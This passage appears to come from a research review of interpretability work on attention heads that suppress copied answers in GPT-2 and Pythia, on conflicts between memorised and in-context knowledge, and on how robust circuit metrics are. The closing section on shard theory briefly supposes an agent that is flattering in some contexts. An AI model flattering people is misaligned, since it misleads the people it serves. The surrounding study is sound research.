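Asking a question instead of repeating the sentence raised the share of true answers about as much as strengthening the heads did. The false answer's usual advantage therefore depends heavily on the repeated wording, which leads the model to complete the sentence the same way again. The 94.0% leaves out 1,403 of the 4,329 questions, on which strengthening the heads led the model to give neither answer. As a share of all the questions, true answers rose from 50% to 64%.

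The third extension showed that many prompts contain the answer. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts concern cars or electronics, and product names such as "Nintendo DS Lite" often begin with the company's name. Strengthening the heads made true answers the majority in only three subject areas: cars, electronics, and internet and telecoms.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this leak in the original dataset. The subject contained the true answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. With attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others, and on 45% of the others it gave neither answer. Much of what looks like recall in GPT-2 small is therefore probably copying from the subject, once the heads have suppressed copying of the false answer. In Pythia 6.9B, the subject contained the answer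 in only about 29% of the prompts. On the rest, strengthening the heads raised true answers from about 30% to about 40%, and this increase is more plausibly recall.

Campregher and colleagues also ran a control that the original study lacked. They scaled randomly chosen heads from the same layers by factors of up to 10, and GPT-2 small still mostly gave the false answer, so the effect is specific to L10H7 and L11H10.

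### Falsehoods or copied tokens

These heads lower the logit of a false answer, and researchers disagree about why. The selective explanation is that they do so because the answer conflicts with what the model learned in training. The general explanation is that they lower the logit of any token that other components are about to copy, true or false. Prompts with a false statement can't distinguish between these explanations, because the copied token is always the false one.

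Campregher and colleagues tested whether the heads act only on falsehoods by replacing the false statement with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If so, strengthening the heads should make no difference here. If the heads instead suppress copying in general, strengthening them should make the model repeat the true answer less often.

The share of true answers fell steadily as the heads grew stronger. In GPT-2 small, it dropped below 90% when the heads' attention was multiplied by 5. It dropped below 70% in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B when attention was multiplied by 10, and Pythia mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead. The heads therefore suppress true statements too.

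The drop is smaller than for false statements, where the same change moved nearly half of GPT-2 small's answers. This difference can arise even if the heads suppress true and false statements equally. Suppose recall adds 10 to the logit of "Apple", copying adds 15 to the logit of whichever company the prompt names, and the word "the" has a logit of 8. The heads subtract 2 from the copied token's logit at normal strength and 10 when strengthened.

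| | False statement, normal heads | False statement, strong heads | True statement, normal heads | True statement, strong heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Apple" | 10 | 10 | 23 | 15 |
| Logit of "Google" | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of "the" | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Answer | Google | Apple | Apple | Apple |

The heads subtract the same amounts in both cases, yet only the false answer loses to a rival. Recall and copying both support a true answer, and it has no strong rival, so it can absorb much more suppression before the model's output changes. Comparing answer rates therefore can't show whether the heads treat true and false statements differently. Testing that would require comparing how much the heads suppress true and false statements that the earlier layers predict equally strongly.

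Wiegman and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the same heads in GPT-2, describing them as copy regulators that penalise the copying of false statements and reward the copying of true ones. Part of the disagreement may come from the metric. With softmax-normalised scores, lowering "Google" raises "Apple" even if the heads do not directly increase the logit for "Apple". The leaked answers may also contribute, because suppressing "Google" lets the model copy the true company from a product name, which could make the heads appear to reward copying true information.

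The evidence from GPT-2 small better supports the general reading. L10H7 suppresses most tokens in the vocabulary when it attends to them, whatever the sentence claims, and in IOI both heads lower the correct name. These results and the test on true statements rule out the possibility that the heads act only on falsehoods. The heads could still suppress a token somewhat more when it conflicts with memory than when it agrees.

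The evidence for Pythia 6.9B is weaker because it comes mainly from the test with true statements, which used attention weights well above their normal values. The question is open for Llama 3.1 8B, where the specialised heads were hard to find.

These experiments don't establish that recall and copying suppress each other. The two negative heads in GPT-2 small act against the copied answer, but the experiments don't show that a false statement makes the recall heads less active. Testing this requires comparing the recall heads' output with and without the false statement, then ablating the copying heads to see whether recall recovers.

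### Heads whose role depends on the prompt

Later studies of knowledge conflicts, cases in which the context contradicts what the model learned, have mostly aimed to control which source the model uses. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) attributes these conflicts to memory heads and context heads in later layers, and uses path patching to find and prune one group or the other. It reports that pruning increased the use of memory by 44.0% or the use of context by 38.5%, depending on which group was pruned. The method assumes that each head consistently draws on one source.

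This assumption looks doubtful in Pythia 6.9B. Campregher and colleagues sorted the prompts by type of answer and found that L20H18 has a strong effect on answers about places and languages but little effect on those about organisations, while L21H7 shows the reverse pattern. Heads L18H10 and L24H5 favour the false answer for some types and the true answer for others. Averaged over all prompts, their contributions to the logit difference are 0.00 and 0.03, so a search that ranks heads by average effect would discard both. In GPT-2 small, the influential heads varied in strength across answer types, but each consistently favoured either the true or the false answer.

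Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can also change with the length and style of the false context. They compared prompts with no conflict, prompts with a single false sentence, and prompts with a coherent passage that argues for the false answer. In Gemma-2b, setting the output of nearly any layer to zero lowered the probability of the memorised answer when there was no conflict, raised it when there was a coherent passage, and had mixed effects when there was a single false sentence. Only 6 of the 26 attention layers and 1 of the 26 MLP layers raised the probability of the memorised answer on all three kinds of prompt when their outputs were removed.

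They then looked at the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the in-context answer on single-sentence conflicts.

| Head | Change in the in-context answer's probability, single sentence | Change, coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Li and colleagues call the four heads "context heads", but if removing a head raises an answer's probability, the intact head suppresses that answer. By this measure, all four suppress the in-context answer on single sentences, but two of them support it on coherent passages. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry information from both training and the prompt at once, and that their role depends on the output of earlier layers.

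A change of role isn't the only possible cause of the measured reversal. On coherent passages, the memorised answer starts with a probability of only 0.03, so damage that makes the model less certain will raise that probability and lower the in-context answer's. Zero ablation often does this kind of damage, which could explain the results for L9H3 and L13H5, but not for the other two heads, whose removal made the in-context answer more likely. Measuring each answer's logit with a less disruptive baseline would show whether L9H3 and L13H5 really change roles.

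On coherent passages, intervening on the single best head raised the memorised answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12. Intervening on the best three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, so an intervention that works alone can fail when combined with others.

Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, works around this by running the model twice. The first run stores the normal outputs of a few heads, and the second adds scaled copies of them back in, so the size of each correction doesn't depend on the other changes. JuICE uses only heads whose scaling helps or does no harm on every kind of conflict. In most tests, it steered six models towards memory or context more reliably than pruning did. This is evidence that the chosen heads are useful for control, but it doesn't show whether they oppose each other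 in an ordinary run.

### Thirty-one models

Most of the head-level results above come from models released before 2025. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated Yu and colleagues' behavioural tests on 31 models, including the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or founded a company.

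Larger models again tended to rely more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between size and memorised answers for capitals. The effect of country frequency held in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, which have 14 and 32 billion parameters. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts reliably. They also acknowledge that their frequency measure comes from general word counts and may not match the text these models were trained on.

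Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, affected models in different directions. On the capitals, it raised the share of memorised answers by 41 percentage points in Ministral-3's instruction-following models and lowered it by 10 points in Qwen3.

Small changes to the prompt had even larger effects. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, placing 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered that share by up to 28 points in Qwen3 and up to 39 in Ministral-3. A coherent passage supporting the false answer raised it in all 31 models.

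Fouilhé and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned the facts. Even without a false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors correctly, so when they repeat a false author from the prompt, there is no memorised answer to suppress. For capitals and official languages, models of at least 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85% of the time, so a false statement about these does conflict with what the models learned in training.

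They traced the two answers through the layers with the logit lens and found that, in every model family, the answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network. This matches the earlier results on GPT-2 and Pythia, but this method identifies only the layers where one answer begins to score higher than the other. Head-level attribution and ablation would be needed to find out whether Qwen3 or Ministral-3 has heads that suppress copied answers. These tests should be repeated across several phrasings, since a head that determines the answer under one template may have little influence under another.

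## How strong the evidence for internal opposition is

Researchers agree that L10H7 lowers the logits of words that GPT-2 small is about to copy, but they don't agree on why. "A suppresses B" can mean any of five things, and evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs beyond the claim above it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A has a negative score for B or for a token | The formula, the baseline and the order of subtraction |
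| Effect | Removing A raises B or the output | An ablation of A in the original model |
| Route | The effect runs from A to B by a known route | A patch of that route alone, with other routes held fixed |
| Generality | The effect holds across prompts, baselines and models | Repeats on new prompts, with a second baseline and in separately trained models |
| Function | A's function is to oppose B | Evidence that training kept A because it opposes B |

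Component A can have a negative score even if deleting it leaves the model's output unchanged, because later components may make up for the loss. Ablating A can show that the model behaves differently without it, but A may affect B indirectly, through a third component or the normalisation divisor. Patching only the direct path from A to B rules out these indirect effects, but only for the prompts tested.

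A claim about A's function is a claim about why A exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In a network, a component's function is the effect for which training kept its weights. The most direct test would be to change the training so that B never develops. If A develops anyway, it doesn't exist to oppose B. Dahiya and Blondin found that suppression develops after copying, which is consistent with suppression being a response to copying but doesn't test that idea.

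### Other explanations of a negative sign

A component may have a negative effect on the right answer because it corrects overconfidence. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to a token that turns out to be right 90% of the time, and 1% to the only alternative. The model's average loss is 0.47. A component that lowers the logit difference by 2.4 brings the probability down to 90% and the loss to 0.33. The component makes the prediction worse in nine cases out of ten but improves it on average. A test set like IOI contains only cases where the leading answer is right, so measurements on it miss this benefit.

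Chance interference between features is harder to rule out. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036, so half of all pairs have a slightly negative cosine. Among a million random directions, the one most opposed to a given feature has a cosine of about −0.18. Searching for the most negative weight will therefore turn up a sizeable one even if training built no inhibition into the model. The filter that Ameisen and colleagues use removes such weights, but it also removes complete inhibition.

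The other two rivals are erasure and an artefact of the baseline.

| Explanation | Does removing A raise B or the token? | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of overconfidence | Yes | A lowers the loss on ordinary text, mainly by limiting confident errors |
| Erasure | Yes | A cancels the same earlier vector whichever tokens that vector favours |
| Chance interference | Yes | The link between the two concepts disappears in a separately trained model |
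| Baseline artefact | Only with some replacement values | The sign changes when the baseline does |

Ablation alone can rule out only the last of these, and only with several baselines. The other three produce real effects, so they remain alternatives to the claim about function.

### How scores depend on the test

Researchers often support a claim about a suppressor by including it in a circuit and checking how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that such a check involves: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what to replace them with, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven published studies they compared had made the same choices.

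Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. They ablated whole components outside the circuit at specific token positions, replacing their outputs with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which matches the circuit's definition more closely, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower when they used outputs from other prompts instead of averages, or ablated every token position instead of specific ones.

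A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. One possible cause is that the ablation weakens components that oppose the right name. The circuit would then understate the opposition in the model.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, with some in the tens of thousands of percent. Such values can arise when the model's logit difference, which is the denominator, is close to zero. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that extreme scores on single samples often come from the definition of the metric rather than from defects in the circuit. But an average close to 100% can combine prompts on which the circuit lacks suppression with prompts on which it has too much.

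Even a network with a known algorithm has no single correct circuit until the researcher chooses an ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny compiled transformer that computes a proportion, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but setting it to zero breaks the computation. Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, even though their search replaced values with ones from other prompts. Once Miller and colleagues matched the correct circuit to the ablation, all three search algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly.

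Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the rest of the network's performance should carry no information about the full model's performance.
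- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year than a given one | Fail | Fail | Fail |

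The equivalence test is sensitive to missing suppressors, since a circuit without them would outperform the full model on most inputs. The circuits that failed the test still have value. The IOI circuit reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model.

Shi and colleagues removed about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little loss of faithfulness. As they removed more from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness rose and fell instead of declining steadily, and they mention the negative heads as an example of the mechanisms that complicate the results. A connection's importance in such a circuit depends on which others remain, so a suppressor that seems dispensable in one version may matter in another.

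### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria single out one explanation of a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They found 85 that made no errors, and these had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as combinations of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every intervention test.

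Widening a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

XOR also illustrates why this matters for claims of opposition. Two formulas give the same output for inputs *x* and *y*:

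XOR = *x* + *y* − 2 · AND(*x*, *y*)

XOR = *x* + *y* + 2 · NAND(*x*, *y*) − 2

In the first description, a unit that detects both inputs suppresses the output. In the second, a unit that is active unless both inputs are present promotes the output, and only a constant is subtracted. Méloux and colleagues excluded such relabellings from their counts to avoid inflating them. For a ReLU neuron, zero activity is a reference point that gives a reason to prefer one description. A direction in the residual stream has no such reference point, so the choice of baseline determines whether the direction opposes an answer or its reverse supports that answer.

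Méloux and colleagues note that having several valid explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. A head that a researcher can use to change the network's answers is useful for control whatever its function. But showing that the head exists to oppose something requires evidence beyond successful control.

Networks this small may not be representative of language models, but Makou and colleagues provide evidence from larger networks. In their copying task, five random words from earlier in a sequence appear again, and the model must produce the word that followed them the first time. The team drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a mixed control, and ran the search three times for each band and model.

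The differences between circuits from different bands had little band-specific effect, although the circuits looked specialised. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Only 1–2% of the connections found for a single band were stable across repeated searches. Adding a band's own connections to the core that all circuits shared improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that band.

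The remaining advantage on a circuit's own band was 0.016–0.029 in accuracy when the researchers ablated with values from other prompts. With zero ablation, the advantage nearly vanished and changed sign in two models, although zero ablation also reduced some models to near-chance accuracy. Because the sign of such a small effect can depend on the ablation baseline, a suppressing connection that appears in one circuit but not in another is weak evidence that the model uses suppression only in the first case.

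### How much the sample matters

An effect can also differ between prompts of the same kind. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. When they instead estimated the effects from gradients, using edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

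If the effects follow a normal distribution and their standard deviation is half the size of their average, the effect has the opposite sign from the average on about 2% of prompts. If the standard deviation is as large as the average, this happens on about 16% of prompts. Averaging over more prompts reduces random error but not any bias in the gradient estimates. A report of suppression should therefore give the share of prompts on which the effect is negative, along with the average.

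The researchers then resampled the prompts 100 times for each of three tasks and three models, and repeated the search each time. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, at which the same two circuits would share about 89.

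Paraphrased prompts gave an average overlap of 0.799, so changing the wording mattered less than resampling in this comparison. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes rephrasing as a more serious problem, because prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits. The two results are compatible if paraphrases sometimes preserve the template. The results on memory and context suggest that the useful test of a suppressor is whether it still has an effect under a new template.

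When only the search settings changed, one variant's IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an overlap of 0.071 with the median circuit. But the IOI circuits in this comparison had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so the low overlap partly reflects a comparison between poor circuits.

The overlap measure also counts every connection equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide a stable core. A strong suppressive connection may appear in every resampled circuit while the weak connections around it appear in only some. Reporting how often that connection appears, and with which sign, would be more informative than reporting the overlap of whole circuits.

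### Auditing the "can't answer" claim

In the attribution graph for the question about Michael Jordan, the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to known entities have a negative influence score on the "can't answer" features. The sign of that score comes from the cross-layer transcoder, not from the model itself.

The effect claim also holds, since inhibiting the known-answer and known-entity features strengthened the "can't answer" features on the Andrej Karpathy question. But the intervention was unusually strong, so it doesn't show how large an effect the known-answer and known-entity features have at ordinary strength. Setting them to zero on a sample of familiar names would measure that.

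The evidence does not establish the claimed route, because the known-answer features may also promote an answer directly. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions that indicate whether a model knows a film, city, player or song. These directions affected refusals and also disrupted the attention of later heads, so some of the influence that Lindsey and colleagues measured may have passed through attention, which their graphs hold fixed.

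There is partial evidence that the mechanism is general. The interventions covered four names in one model. Even if all four had been random draws and clear successes, the result would be compatible, at the usual 5% level, with a mechanism that operates for only 47% of names. Ruling out rates below 95% would require 59 successes in 59 random draws. *Do I Know This Entity?* adds independent evidence that recognising an entity influences refusal in another model, but it does not show that this happens through the same inhibitory link.

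The same study found the directions in a base model, before the training that produces a chat assistant, and they still steered refusals in the chat version. If Claude 3.5 Haiku developed in the same way, its features for known entities came first, probably because recognising a name helps to predict text, and later training connected them to refusal. Opposing refusal would then be a later use of these features. Comparing the features before and after chat training in the same model could test this.

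### From suppressing components to competing values

Some alignment researchers would further conclude from results like these that two groups of components that suppress each other might be competing values. Under shard theory, a trained agent's values consist of many influences on its decisions, each triggered by particular contexts. For example, an agent might be candid in one setting and flattering in another, and the two influences would compete in a situation that triggers both.

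The case for internal opposition is strongest where the groups of components have recognisable triggers and push towards recognisable outcomes. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this better than L10H7 does, because they respond to whether a name is familiar and influence whether the model answers. Suppression between such groups would also explain how an agent reaches a clear decision, since the stronger influence would weaken the other instead of blending with it.

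However, mutual inhibition also occurs in networks that don't plausibly have values. In InceptionV1, which only classifies images, the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku is of suppression in one direction, from recognition to the "can't answer" features, so it isn't yet an example of mutual suppression.

Mutual suppression between components is neither necessary nor sufficient for competing values. Components that oppose each other can serve a single goal. In an agent that buys goods and cares only about profit, features for the expected resale price would promote buying, and features for the cost would suppress it. Two values could also compete without any suppression if each added to the score of a different action, as recall and copying may do.

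As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Under one cue, the model copied a token from the prompt, and under the other it ignored the prompt and used a memorised mapping. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components in six trained models. A first experiment could give such a model both cues at once, with conflicting answers, and test whether removing the copying group makes the memory group more active. Ablating the groups separately and together would distinguish suppression from redundancy.

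That would test competition between rules. A test of competition between values would need each group to favour an outcome the agent can reach in several ways. One could reward an agent for finishing quickly in one context and for asking permission in another, leave some ways of doing each out of training, and then create situations where the two conflict. A second agent, trained to maximise a single score that combines speed and permission, would be the comparison.

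| Test | Separate values | One objective that weighs both |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the group for speed during a conflict | The group for permission may become more active | The group for permission may become more active |
| Strengthen the group for speed in new situations | The agent chooses faster actions, including kinds it never practised | The change may be just as broad |
| Train further for speed in its own context | Conflicts shift towards speed, while behaviour in the other context changes little | The balance shifts in both contexts |

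Finding suppression would not be enough to tell the two agents apart. The third test comes closest, because it should be possible to change separate, context-triggered values one at a time. If the copying and memory groups in the simpler experiment compete without suppressing each other, then failing to find suppression in a larger model would not be evidence against competing values.
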